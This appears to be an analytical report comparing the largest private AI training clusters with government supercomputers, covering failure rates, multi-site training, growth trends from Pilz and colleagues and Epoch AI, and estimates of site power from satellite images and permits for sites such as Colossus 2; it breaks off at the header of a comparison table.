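Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance and updates. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software restarted the job from its last saved state nearly every time, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times. The job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

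Meta's largest job ran on 16,384 GPUs working as one machine for weeks. That is somewhat more than the 14,400 GPUs in Eagle's HPL run, but only two-thirds of the cluster.

Later reports cover larger jobs and higher efficiency. The table includes two results from ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, as given in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. The last column shows the share of the chips' peak computing rate used to train the model.

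| Job | Chips | Place | Time spent training | Share of peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | One building | Over 90% | 38–41% |
| ByteDance, MegaScale | 12,288 GPUs | Not given | Not given | 55% |
| ByteDance, ByteRobust | 9,600 GPUs | Not given | 97% | Not given |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several pods of 8,960 TPUs | Several data centres | 93% | Not given |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 GPUs | Not given | 95–97% | Not given |
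| Meta, short test | 98,304 H100s | Four buildings | 80% (calculated) | 45% if 16-bit, 23% if 8-bit |

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) is a secondary source for ByteDance's figures. The percentages in the fourth column are not strictly comparable, because Google counts the time its chips spent computing, including steps they had to repeat.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the two newer Meta jobs. The test with 98,304 GPUs ran 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters, each on 8,192 GPUs. It sustained about 450 teraflop/s per GPU, or 44 exaflop/s in all. Meta could run only one such experiment and kept it short, so the test shows that the GPUs could all work on one model, but not how well they would do so for months.

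Failures are the main difficulty at this size. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that on 100,000 GPUs something fails every 18 minutes. The usual method is to restart the whole job, which takes up to 10 minutes at this scale, leaving 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. Their new method restarts only the copy with the failed GPU. All the GPUs stop for about 3 minutes, and for the other 7 minutes of the repair 11 of the 12 copies carry on:

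(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%.

Both percentages are calculated from the estimated failure rate, which looks rather high. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and the usual method would also reach 80%. Larger jobs may fail in ways that smaller ones don't, so the true figure could lie anywhere in between.

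The same failure rates allow a rough test of Joubert's argument. A training job can resume from a saved state, but a standard HPL run that fails has to start again. If Meta ran HPL on the 98,304 GPUs, filled 80% of their memory, and matched Eagle's speed per GPU, the run would take about 64 minutes. If failures come at random, every m minutes on average, the chance of getting through t minutes without one is e^(−t/m). That is about 3% when m is 18 and 28% when m is 50, so Meta would need about 4 to 35 attempts on average. A smaller problem would finish sooner and be more likely to succeed, but its measured speed would be lower. Joubert is right that 100,000 working GPUs don't guarantee a score, but instability alone seems unlikely to stop an owner willing to keep trying for a few days.

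### Training across buildings and across the country

The largest jobs no longer fit in one building. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta joined several neighbouring buildings into one network. A message between two buildings takes 30 times as long as one between two GPUs in the same rack. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model inside one building, where its GPUs exchange data constantly, and sends only the gradients between buildings.

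Google has used the same arrangement over longer distances since its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) describes how Google trained the largest of them on pods of 4,096 TPUs in several data centres, keeping the copies of the model synchronised. For Gemini 2.5, Google used several of the larger 8,960-chip pods. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted that job several times an hour. After each failure, Google's software continued without the failed group of chips at about 97% of full speed. This lost only tens of seconds, whereas earlier jobs had waited 10 minutes or more for replacement machines. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats, and roughly 89% of the time went to new progress.

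OpenAI also used several data centres for GPT-4.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), though neither company has published the distances between its sites. Companies usually spread a job across sites because local power is limited. *CrossPipe* (2025) cites this limit and the risk that an outage at a single large site stops the whole job.

Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, described them as "a network of sites supporting that one job". Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, said that nobody had yet run into the problem of training across regions, because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. His claim is hard to accept given Google's reports, at least for training across several data centres. Microsoft's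 announcements also don't include the chip count or efficiency of a job that ran at both sites, so they are weaker evidence than Google's or Meta's reports.

The distance is not a great obstacle to training. Light takes about 5.6 milliseconds to cover 700 miles of fibre, while a step in Meta's large test took about 20 seconds. The volume of data is a bigger concern. A model with two trillion parameters produces about 4 terabytes of gradients at two bytes each, and sending them to the other site within one 20-second step requires 1.6 terabits per second. Modern optical fibre can carry that. Microsoft had ample fibre, as it had added more than 120,000 miles in a year, according to *Infinite scale* (2025).

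HPL is much more sensitive to communication delays. Before each step, the processors compare the leading coefficients they hold to find the largest. LineShine did this 37.6 million times, or once every 0.43 milliseconds. If each comparison had to wait for one message to travel 700 miles, the waiting alone would take about 59 hours. A careful layout could keep each comparison within one site, but the program would still have to move a lot of other data between sites. A pair of sites could therefore train a model efficiently and still get a poor HPL score.

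Sites can avoid most of this traffic by exchanging results less often. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained one small model on three supercomputers. Each site worked alone for 1,000 steps before the sites combined their results, and communication added only 6% to the running time. After 20,000 steps the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, was 34.7, worse than the 28.2 of a model trained in one place. The researchers described the benefit of training this way as "operational rather than competitive".

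### Whether AI needs such large machines

Lockwood, who helped run a very large training cluster at Microsoft and now works for the data-storage company VAST, argued in May 2026 that AI developers no longer need giant supercomputers. Lockwood first made the argument in a conference talk and described it as part fact, part extrapolation and part opinion.

It is based mainly on one model. After GPT-4 succeeded in 2023, Microsoft built a much larger machine to train its successor. OpenAI released the resulting model in February 2025, began to phase it out two months later and withdrew it in July. Lockwood doesn't name the model, but the dates fit GPT-4.5. It cost 15 times as much per token (a word or piece of a word) as OpenAI's standard model. Lockwood infers from the price that answering one request took about 120 GPUs, compared with 8 for the standard model. Training was also difficult because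 the new hardware failed in ways nobody had seen before, and specialists had to watch it day and night.

Meanwhile OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was a great success. Lockwood thinks OpenAI trained it on an older and smaller cluster, because the two models came out close together and Microsoft had mentioned only one new giant machine. On this view, developers learned that better methods helped more than bigger machines, and Fairwater and Rainier went ahead largely because their owners had committed the money years earlier.

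Lockwood still sees a use for very large clusters. A job that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs could take three days on 100,000, for roughly the same total cost. Staff would have fewer nights to cover, and a run that went wrong would waste days instead of weeks. In records of about two dozen production runs, Lockwood found that developers mostly trained medium-sized models on medium-sized clusters, for hours or days.

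The practical observations are more convincing than the general conclusion. One disappointing model is weak evidence that larger ones aren't worth training, and the account of where OpenAI trained its reasoning model is an inference. It isn't clear whether the couple of dozen runs include any from the leading developers. Meta was still preparing for jobs on 100,000 GPUs in February 2026. The tenfold speed-up also assumes ideal conditions. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs for Llama 3 without changing the amount of text per step, each GPU's processing rate fell by 7% because each copy of the model had less work to do between exchanges.

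Microsoft disagrees with Lockwood about the need for scale but agrees that the work has changed. It describes training as a range of separate tasks, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its scores, and the generation of artificial training data. Several clusters can share much of this work without acting as one machine.

### Where one machine ends

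It isn't obvious from these reports what a ranking of single machines should count as one machine. In the first half of 2024, Meta would have ranked differently depending on whether the list counted the GPUs in its largest published job (16,384), its largest cluster (24,576) or its plans for the year (350,000).

The TOP500 counts whatever the owner can run HPL on as one system, which favours tightly connected machines. Pilz and colleagues limit a cluster to one campus, so Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are two entries even if it trains one model on both. A ranking by the number of chips in one synchronised job would suit Google best. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues could rank Colossus first in September 2025 only because they left Google out, and Google hasn't published how many pods it used for Gemini 2.5. The companies' ranking therefore depends partly on how a cluster is defined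 and partly on numbers that only the companies have.

The choice of unit matters less for comparing companies with governments. Meta's test sustained about 44 exaflop/s with all its GPUs training one model in a single job. El Capitan had the best HPL-MxP result on the June 2026 list, at 16.7 exaflop/s. The two programs do different work, and Meta didn't give its number format, so the ratio of 2.6 is only approximate. But both are rates that the machines achieved in short number formats.

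## What compiled datasets show: when companies took the lead and how fast the gap grew

Finding when companies took the lead requires a list of both public and private clusters that gives each one's starting date and its speed in a common number format. Pilz and colleagues compiled the fullest such list for 2019 to early 2025. By their figures, a Meta cluster had overtaken the largest government machine in 16-bit speed by early 2024. Their list leaves out most private clusters, so a company could have taken the lead earlier. By March 2025, the largest known company cluster was about four and a half times as fast as the largest known government machine.

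### How the researchers found the clusters

Pilz and colleagues searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from January 2019 to March 2025, and also searched country by country. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract cluster names and chip counts from the results. They found more than 20,000 websites and, after merging duplicates, about 2,500 possible clusters, which they checked by hand. They added clusters from MLPerf results and a dataset of notable AI models, as well as machines from the TOP500, whose GPU numbers they worked out from core counts. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

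This gave 825 entries. The researchers excluded 99 that were too small or otherwise outside their definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not have been single clusters, 15 whose existence was doubtful, and 113 that were still only planned. Of the remaining 470, 389 started running in 2019 or later.

The comparison uses peak 16-bit speeds for both government machines and companies' clusters. About 92% of the systems support that format, and few developers trained at 8 bits in the early 2020s.

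### The leader in each year

The table gives the fastest cluster Pilz and colleagues knew of at each date. The H100-equivalents are also calculated at 16-bit precision, and the costs are in 2025 dollars.

| Date | Leader | Owner | 16-bit peak, exaflop/s | H100-equivalents | Chips | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | Oak Ridge, US | 3.46 | 3,492 | 28,000 | $200 million |
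| June 2020 | Summit | Oak Ridge, US | 3.46 | 3,492 | 28,000 | $200 million |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Public, China | 5.95 | 6,008 | 108,000 | Not known |
| June 2022 | Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | 14.4 | 14,566 | 38,000 | $600 million |
| June 2023 | Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | 14.4 | 14,566 | 38,000 | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24.3 | 24,576 | 25,000 | $900 million |
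| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 198 | 200,000 | 200,000 | $7 billion |

OceanLight is the least certain entry. Few details are public, and it has never appeared on the TOP500. Pilz and colleagues weren't sure whether to count its processors as AI chips, since they mainly do the work of ordinary CPUs. Without OceanLight, Summit would presumably have kept the lead until Frontier arrived, so leaving it out doesn't affect the crossover.

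A company took the lead between June 2023 and June 2024. Meta was already using two clusters when it announced them in March 2024, and each was 1.7 times as fast as Frontier in 16-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues usually date a cluster by the first public report of it, and they expect most of their dates to be a few weeks to a few months late, so the true date for Meta's clusters could be late 2023 or the first weeks of 2024.

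### Whether a company was already ahead in 2023

The 14,400 H100s in the November 2023 HPL run of Microsoft's Eagle have a combined 16-bit peak of 14.2 exaflop/s, about 1% less than Frontier's. Another 170 GPUs would have put Microsoft ahead, and the run may not have used all the GPUs at the site.

Amazon may have been further ahead. In 2023 it announced clusters of 20,000 H100s, which would have been 37% faster than Frontier. Pilz and colleagues left them out because Amazon didn't say that each cluster was on a single campus. That was right under their definition, but it makes the date in the table depend partly on how Amazon worded its announcement.

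Nvidia's sales also make a crossover in 2023 plausible. By one estimate that Pilz and colleagues cite, Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100s that year. A buyer needed 15,000 of them, or 3%, on one campus to match Frontier. Microsoft probably accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue in 2023. If it received the same share of the H100s, it had about 95,000, more than six times as many as it needed. It would be a little surprising if no company had put 15,000 in one place by December.

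A crossover in late 2022 is harder to believe. Before the H100 became common, a company would have needed about 46,000 A100s to match Frontier, and Meta's research cluster had 16,000 when it was finished in 2023. Google is the main uncertainty, because it makes its own chips and publishes little about where it puts them. To match Frontier, it would have needed about 13 TPU v4 pods, each with 4,096 chips, on one campus. In the months before Frontier started, about 19,000 A100s or six of Google's pods would have beaten OceanLight, so a company might have led briefly in early 2022 and then lost the lead to Frontier.

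A cluster missing from the list could also push the crossover later, but only if a government owned it. The most likely place for one is China, where owners have become more secretive since the US began imposing sanctions on Chinese supercomputing centres. The market research firm IDC estimated China's total 16-bit capacity at 417 exaflop/s at the end of 2023. A single public machine would have needed about 6% of that to beat Meta's cluster. This is possible, but the list contains no evidence of such a machine.

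### When the lead became secure

El Capitan, which entered the TOP500 in November 2024, has a 16-bit peak of about 44 exaflop/s, 1.8 times that of Meta's cluster. It would have retaken the lead from Meta for governments if xAI hadn't brought Colossus online two months earlier. With its first 100,000 H100s, Colossus had 2.3 times El Capitan's peak.

Later evidence suggests that another company cluster was also ahead of El Capitan. In a June 2026 list of record-holding sites, Epoch AI puts Google's data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, at 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. That count uses 8-bit rates, but it is almost twice El Capitan's count in either format. Pilz and colleagues' table omits the site, and the largest cluster it lists for two months earlier was less than a third of Papillion's size. Data centres usually fill up in stages, so Papillion probably passed Frontier's level well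 before August. This is the clearest case of a missing private cluster that could move the crossover date earlier.

Companies were therefore roughly level with Frontier by November 2023 and ahead of it by March 2024. From September 2024, their lead was too large for any likely error in the chip counts to reverse.

### How fast each side grew

Pilz and colleagues estimated growth from the 57 clusters that ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit arithmetic when they first ran. They plotted the logarithm of each cluster's speed against its starting date and fitted a straight line, which represents growth by a constant factor. The slope gives that factor. Speed grew by a factor of 2.54 a year (90% confidence interval of 2.35 to 2.74), doubling about every nine months.

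They also fitted separate trends for companies and for public owners, meaning governments and universities. The table gives annual growth factors, with 90% intervals in brackets. The 8-bit trends begin only in July 2021.

| Quantity | Leading company clusters | Leading public clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit rate | 2.69 (2.47–2.92) | 1.9 (1.6–2.2) |
| 8-bit rate | 3.17 (2.78–3.61) | 1.79 (1.46–2.19) |
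| Number of chips, leaders at 8 bits | 2.14 (1.85–2.47) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| 8-bit rate per chip | 1.48 (1.36–1.61) | 1.48 (1.31–1.67) |
| Hardware cost, leaders at 8 bits | 2.39 (2.09–2.73) | 1.34 (1.09–1.65) |

If both groups had really grown at the same 16-bit rate, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. But the intervals reflect only how far the known clusters scatter around the trend line. They don't account for unreported clusters, most of which belong to companies, so the figures in the company column are more uncertain than their intervals suggest.

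Both groups grew faster than the top of the TOP500. Benhari and colleagues, cited by Pilz and colleagues, found that the speed of the No. 1 machine rose 45% a year between 1994 and 2023. The pace has hardly changed recently, with the leading score growing about 43% a year from Summit to LineShine.

Comparing 2.54 with 1.45 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it sets the ten fastest AI clusters against a single machine. The leaders in the earlier table allow a closer match. From Summit in June 2019 to Colossus in March 2025, the top 16-bit rate rose 57-fold in five and three-quarter years:

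57^(1/5.75) ≈ 2.0 a year.

This is lower than 2.54 because Summit was exceptionally large for its time. Pilz and colleagues found several other machines from 2017 and 2018 that lie well above the later trend, and they couldn't tell whether these were the largest of their day or their list was missing others. Even so, the performance of the fastest AI cluster grew much more quickly than that of the fastest machine on the TOP500.

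### Better chips and more money

Pilz and colleagues say AI clusters grew faster than TOP500 machines partly because AI chips, which designers could specialise for matrix arithmetic, improved faster than CPUs, and partly because companies increased their spending quickly in the 2020s while the government budgets behind most TOP500 leaders grew slowly. Pilz and colleagues also describe a cycle in which products such as GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, attracted investment. That investment paid for larger clusters and better models, which attracted more users.

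Better chips help explain why 16-bit speeds grew faster than HPL scores, but they don't explain why companies overtook governments, because laboratories buy AI chips too. At 8 bits, the rate per chip grew 1.48-fold a year in both groups, while the number of chips more than doubled each year for companies and grew by about a fifth for public owners. When each machine is measured in the fastest format it supports, the number of chips grew 1.83-fold a year for companies and 1.11-fold for public owners, while the rate per chip rose slightly faster for public owners. The intervals for public owners are wide because there are fewer public machines, but the two groups' intervals for chip numbers don't overlap.

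Spending therefore better explains the crossover. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion, against about $600 million each for Frontier and El Capitan. They estimated the Colossus figure by multiplying the price of the chips by 1.64 to cover the rest of the servers, 1.23 for the network between servers and 0.85 for a bulk discount. This implies a price of about $20,000 per GPU. They expect nine in ten of their cost estimates to be within about a factor of three of the true cost. Even a third of $7 billion would be almost four times what either government machine cost.

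But Colossus cost about 12 times as much as El Capitan and was only 4.5 times as fast at 16 bits, so El Capitan provided about 2.6 times as much 16-bit computing per dollar. This may be partly because national laboratories negotiate better prices. One trade report implies that Oak Ridge got nearly 50% off the GPUs for Summit. Some of the difference may also come from how the costs were obtained, since El Capitan's was reported and Colossus's was estimated with a standard 15% discount.

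Meta's cluster, which overtook Frontier, had newer chips and cost an estimated $900 million, only 1.5 times as much as Frontier. Spending jumped with Colossus, which led the table nine months later and cost nearly eight times as much as Meta's cluster.

### Private ownership and the missing clusters

The shift to private ownership goes well beyond the largest machines. Companies owned a little under 40% of the total 16-bit capacity in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. Clusters with mixed ownership, or with more than a quarter of their funding from a government, made up the rest. Total capacity grew 2.7-fold a year for companies and 1.8-fold for the public sector, according to Epoch AI. Governments usually build a few research machines, while a large technology company may build dozens of clusters, partly to run its models for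 users.

These percentages cover only the clusters in the dataset, although Epoch AI describes them as shares of "global AI computing capacity". Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and their coverage varies by company. They found about 43% of Meta's H100s and 5% of Google's, less than 4% of Google's own TPUs, and nothing for Apple. Governments are generally much more open about their machines than companies are, so the dataset covers those machines better.

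Pilz and colleagues also checked their dataset's coverage against the 25 largest known training runs. They could match about half to a cluster that the developer used or might plausibly have used, and they found official confirmation for only about a third. They had no cluster for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the leading models of 2024. Most of the developers of those models presumably had access to a large machine, but the dataset doesn't show where those machines were.

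### A check from chip sales

Researchers can estimate total capacity from chip sales without finding any clusters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses chipmakers' revenue, average prices and disclosures about shipments to estimate how many chips of each type Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, then converts the total to 8-bit H100-equivalents. Most of the estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable and those for Amazon the least.

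*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published by Epoch AI in January 2026, put the worldwide total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI later estimated that the total had tripled during 2025, which implies about 5 million at the start of that year and about 6 million by March. The American, Chinese and EU clusters in Pilz and colleagues' dataset added up to about 1 million in March, or 17% of the total, which is within their own estimate of 10–20%. The two methods agree, and one starts from chip sales while the other starts from individual clusters. They are not fully independent, however, because both rely partly on press reports and analysts.

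The sales figures also suggest that 80% is too low for the private share. Public machines made up about 15% of the dataset in 2025, or very roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents. If the dataset contained every public machine in the world, their true share would have been about 2.5%. It surely missed some, especially in China, so the true share was probably between 2.5% and 15%. The same bias affects the 2019 figure, so companies may already have owned well over 40% that year. The sales estimates can't be used to check this because they begin in 2022.

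Estimates of who bought the chips also show companies in the lead. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is nearly as large as the share Pilz and colleagues reported for all companies. The five companies' capacity was more than 10 million H100-equivalents, about 240 times that of El Capitan.

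Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so most of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use appears under Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon or Google. A university that rents GPUs doesn't appear. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China, and they include chips that owners have received but not yet installed; installation can take weeks or months. They also don't show how many chips are on one campus, so they can't by themselves show when companies took the lead.

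Sales figures support the timing, since companies drew level with Frontier at the end of 2023, the year their purchases rose fastest. According to Epoch AI, the amount of new AI computing capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold that year, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

### The record since March 2025

Epoch AI later renamed the dataset *GPU Clusters*, because many of the systems do work other than AI, and last updated it in September 2025. The gap between the private and public sectors barely changed, and in May 2025 El Capitan still had less than a quarter of Colossus's computing performance.

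Epoch AI has since moved its effort to a dataset of AI data centres, which uses satellite images and building permits. This dataset extends the record, but it can't replace the older list for the years before the crossover because it mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later. The table gives the largest known site at each date, in 8-bit H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has acquired.

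| Date | Largest site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
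| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

Using figures up to May 2026, Cottier (2026) calculated in *Largest AI Data Center* that the record had doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. That is faster than the nine-month doubling time Pilz and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, and the May record was well above the 500,000 they had extrapolated for June 2026.

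The last row comes from Epoch AI's figures for late November, which also put Oracle's site in Abilene at just over a million. Some of the dataset's forecasts have been more accurate than others. When it launched the dataset, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million in 2026, and it did. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach a million by October, but it was at about 770,000 at the end of November.

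Coverage has improved a good deal. The sites in the dataset held 5.2 million of an estimated 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of March 2026, or 26%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave the share as 44% in September, after the list had grown to 86 sites. By December Epoch AI estimated 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A larger site could still be missing, though its buildings and power supply would make it harder to hide than an average one.

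The largest site has grown at about the same pace as the industry. Colossus held about 3.3% of the world's AI capacity in March 2025, and New Carlisle held 3.4% a year later. Companies could keep breaking the record by buying more chips, without concentrating a larger share of them at one site. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total capacity grew a further 2.6-fold in the latest year measured.

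The gap with governments has grown faster than the fitted trends imply. Annual growth of 2.69-fold for companies and 1.9-fold for public owners would raise the ratio between them by about 40% a year. The actual ratio at 16-bit precision rose from 1.7 in June 2024, when Meta's cluster led Frontier, to 4.5 in March 2025, when Colossus led El Capitan. Colossus 2 now has about 33 times El Capitan's capacity, assuming its chips are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as the H100 is.

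Part of this increase comes from a looser definition. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them, while Pilz and colleagues required a single campus. A stricter count might reduce Colossus 2's lead, but half of its chips would still have about 17 times El Capitan's capacity. The timing of government purchases also matters, because El Capitan's capacity has stayed the same since 2024, while the company record has risen more than sevenfold since March 2025.

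## What satellite images, permits and power figures show

Epoch AI estimates the size of most of the largest AI sites from their buildings. An owner can keep its GPU count secret, but nearly all the electricity the GPUs use turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. An analyst can estimate the site's power from that equipment, then estimate the number of chips from the power. By this method, the largest private site in September 2026 had about 15 times the power of the largest machine on the TOP500.

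### From cooling fans to a chip count

An analyst first has to find the site, and news reports often name only a county. Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. It searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings there because they matched Amazon's in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, a modern AI data centre has cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

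The estimate then takes five steps:

1. The analyst identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and their fans, preferably in images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.
2. A statistical model converts the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of each unit into the heat the unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted this model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
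3. The analyst multiplies the capacity of one unit by the number of units, then divides by an overhead for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the IT power.
4. Documents provide a check. Diesel backup generators need air-quality permits, which list the capacity of each generator. The total often matches the site's peak demand, but the largest sites increasingly have backup for only part of it. Utility filings and substations indicate how much power the grid can deliver.
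5. The analyst divides the IT power by the power needed to run one chip:

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and other parts that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers equipment outside those servers, such as network switches. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI assumes that the owner installed the type it was buying three months earlier.

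One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a test of the second step. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit says the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every 3 gallons a minute carries away 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts.

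The model isn't always this close. Where Epoch AI had some other reference value, such as a chip count, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those cases, so its errors at new sites are probably larger. Epoch AI expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

The largest errors come from misreading an image. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, so outsiders would find this step the hardest to repeat.

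Using several independent sources for one site reduces the risk of error. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147 megawatts.

A wrong guess about a site's chips can distort an estimate of its computing capacity more than an error in its power figure. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 provides about 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power with Nvidia's recent GPUs, and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana provides about 790 with Trainium2 chips. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, provides about 480 with its own Ascend chips. The same power can supply about two and a half times as much computing at one site as at another.

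### Colossus 2, image by image

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) follows xAI's second Memphis site from cleared land to nearly a gigawatt.

| Date | What the images showed | Estimated IT power, megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | 0 | 0 |
| September 2025 | 121 chillers in place, gas turbines not fully connected | No estimate | No estimate |
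| October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 239 | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | One array of large dry coolers running, a second half built | 490 | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power | 946 | 1,112,000 |

The September 2025 image is enough for a chip count. Epoch AI estimated that the 121 chillers could support 200 megawatts. One of Nvidia's GB200-generation GPUs draws up to 1.2 kilowatts, and with both overheads it needs about 2.1 kilowatts:

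200 megawatts ÷ 2.1 kilowatts ≈ 95,000 GPUs.

SpaceX, now xAI's owner, later disclosed the actual number in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. The first cluster had about 110,000 "GB200 processors" and 210 megawatts of "compute power", so the estimate from the image was about 14% too low.

The filing's 110,000 processors are probably individual GPUs, since 210 megawatts divided by 110,000 is 1.9 kilowatts, about what one GPU and its share of a server need. The number could also have meant 220,000 GPUs, because Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a module that holds two. Epoch AI took the filing's term "compute power" to mean the power of the GPU servers alone and multiplied it by 1.14 to get the 239 megawatts in the table.

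It calculated the 946 megawatts in the same way, from about 830 megawatts of server power. The best-known figure for Colossus 2 therefore comes mainly from the company's filing, with the images as a check. The images were still needed because the filing described the last 400 megawatts as the next phase of expansion. By June 2026 the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the power supply about 900. Both are slightly below 946, but the differences are well within the method's usual error. If the filing's "compute power" already included the network, the true figure would be about 830.

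Images can also conflict with an owner's claims. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that a satellite image published by Epoch AI showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that 239 megawatts of IT power were in operation that month.

New Carlisle had overtaken Colossus 2 by October, with 1,037 megawatts. By late November Colossus 2 was ahead again, at 1,246 megawatts according to Epoch AI.

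### The gas turbines in Memphis

xAI publicised how fast it had built the first Colossus and how many GPUs it had installed. Outsiders worked out where the electricity came from. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, cites a May 2025 document from the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water. The utility was supplying 150 megawatts, and xAI had asked for another 150. By then xAI had 200,000 GPUs on the site, which needed roughly 280 megawatts at full load, so the grid could cover only a little more than half.

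Gas turbines made up the difference. According to Cleanview, the first mobile generators arrived about four months before Colossus started up in September 2024. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, had the site photographed from the air and counted 35 turbines, although xAI had applied to permit only 15. Thermal images suggested that 33 were running. *Colossus 1 & 2*, from gentic.news, puts the turbines' total capacity at 420 megawatts and says they initially had no permits.

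The turbines showed that Colossus was using far more power than the grid supplied, but they would have been a poor guide to its size. Together with the grid connection, they could provide 570 megawatts, about twice what the GPUs needed. xAI presumably wanted spare units for breakdowns and maintenance, and perhaps for later expansion. Generating capacity gives an upper limit on a cluster's power use, but actual use can be well below it.

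For Colossus 2, xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant site in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, and ran transmission lines from there to the data centre. Epoch AI suggests xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval. The site's turbines weren't fully connected on 8 September 2025 but appeared to be by 19 October, so the first GPUs probably started work between those dates.

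Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* gives the gas plant's capacity as 1.2 gigawatts. If cooling and electrical losses add 40% to the IT load, as Epoch AI usually assumes for such a site, the plant could run about 860 megawatts of IT equipment, close to the 900 megawatts Epoch AI estimates from the power supply.

### Private sites and ranked machines compared

The published power figures measure different things, so the last column of the table converts them all to peak IT power. For the ranked machines, that is the TOP500 figure multiplied by Pilz and colleagues' factor of 1.5.

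| Machine | Published figure, megawatts | What it measures | Peak IT power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
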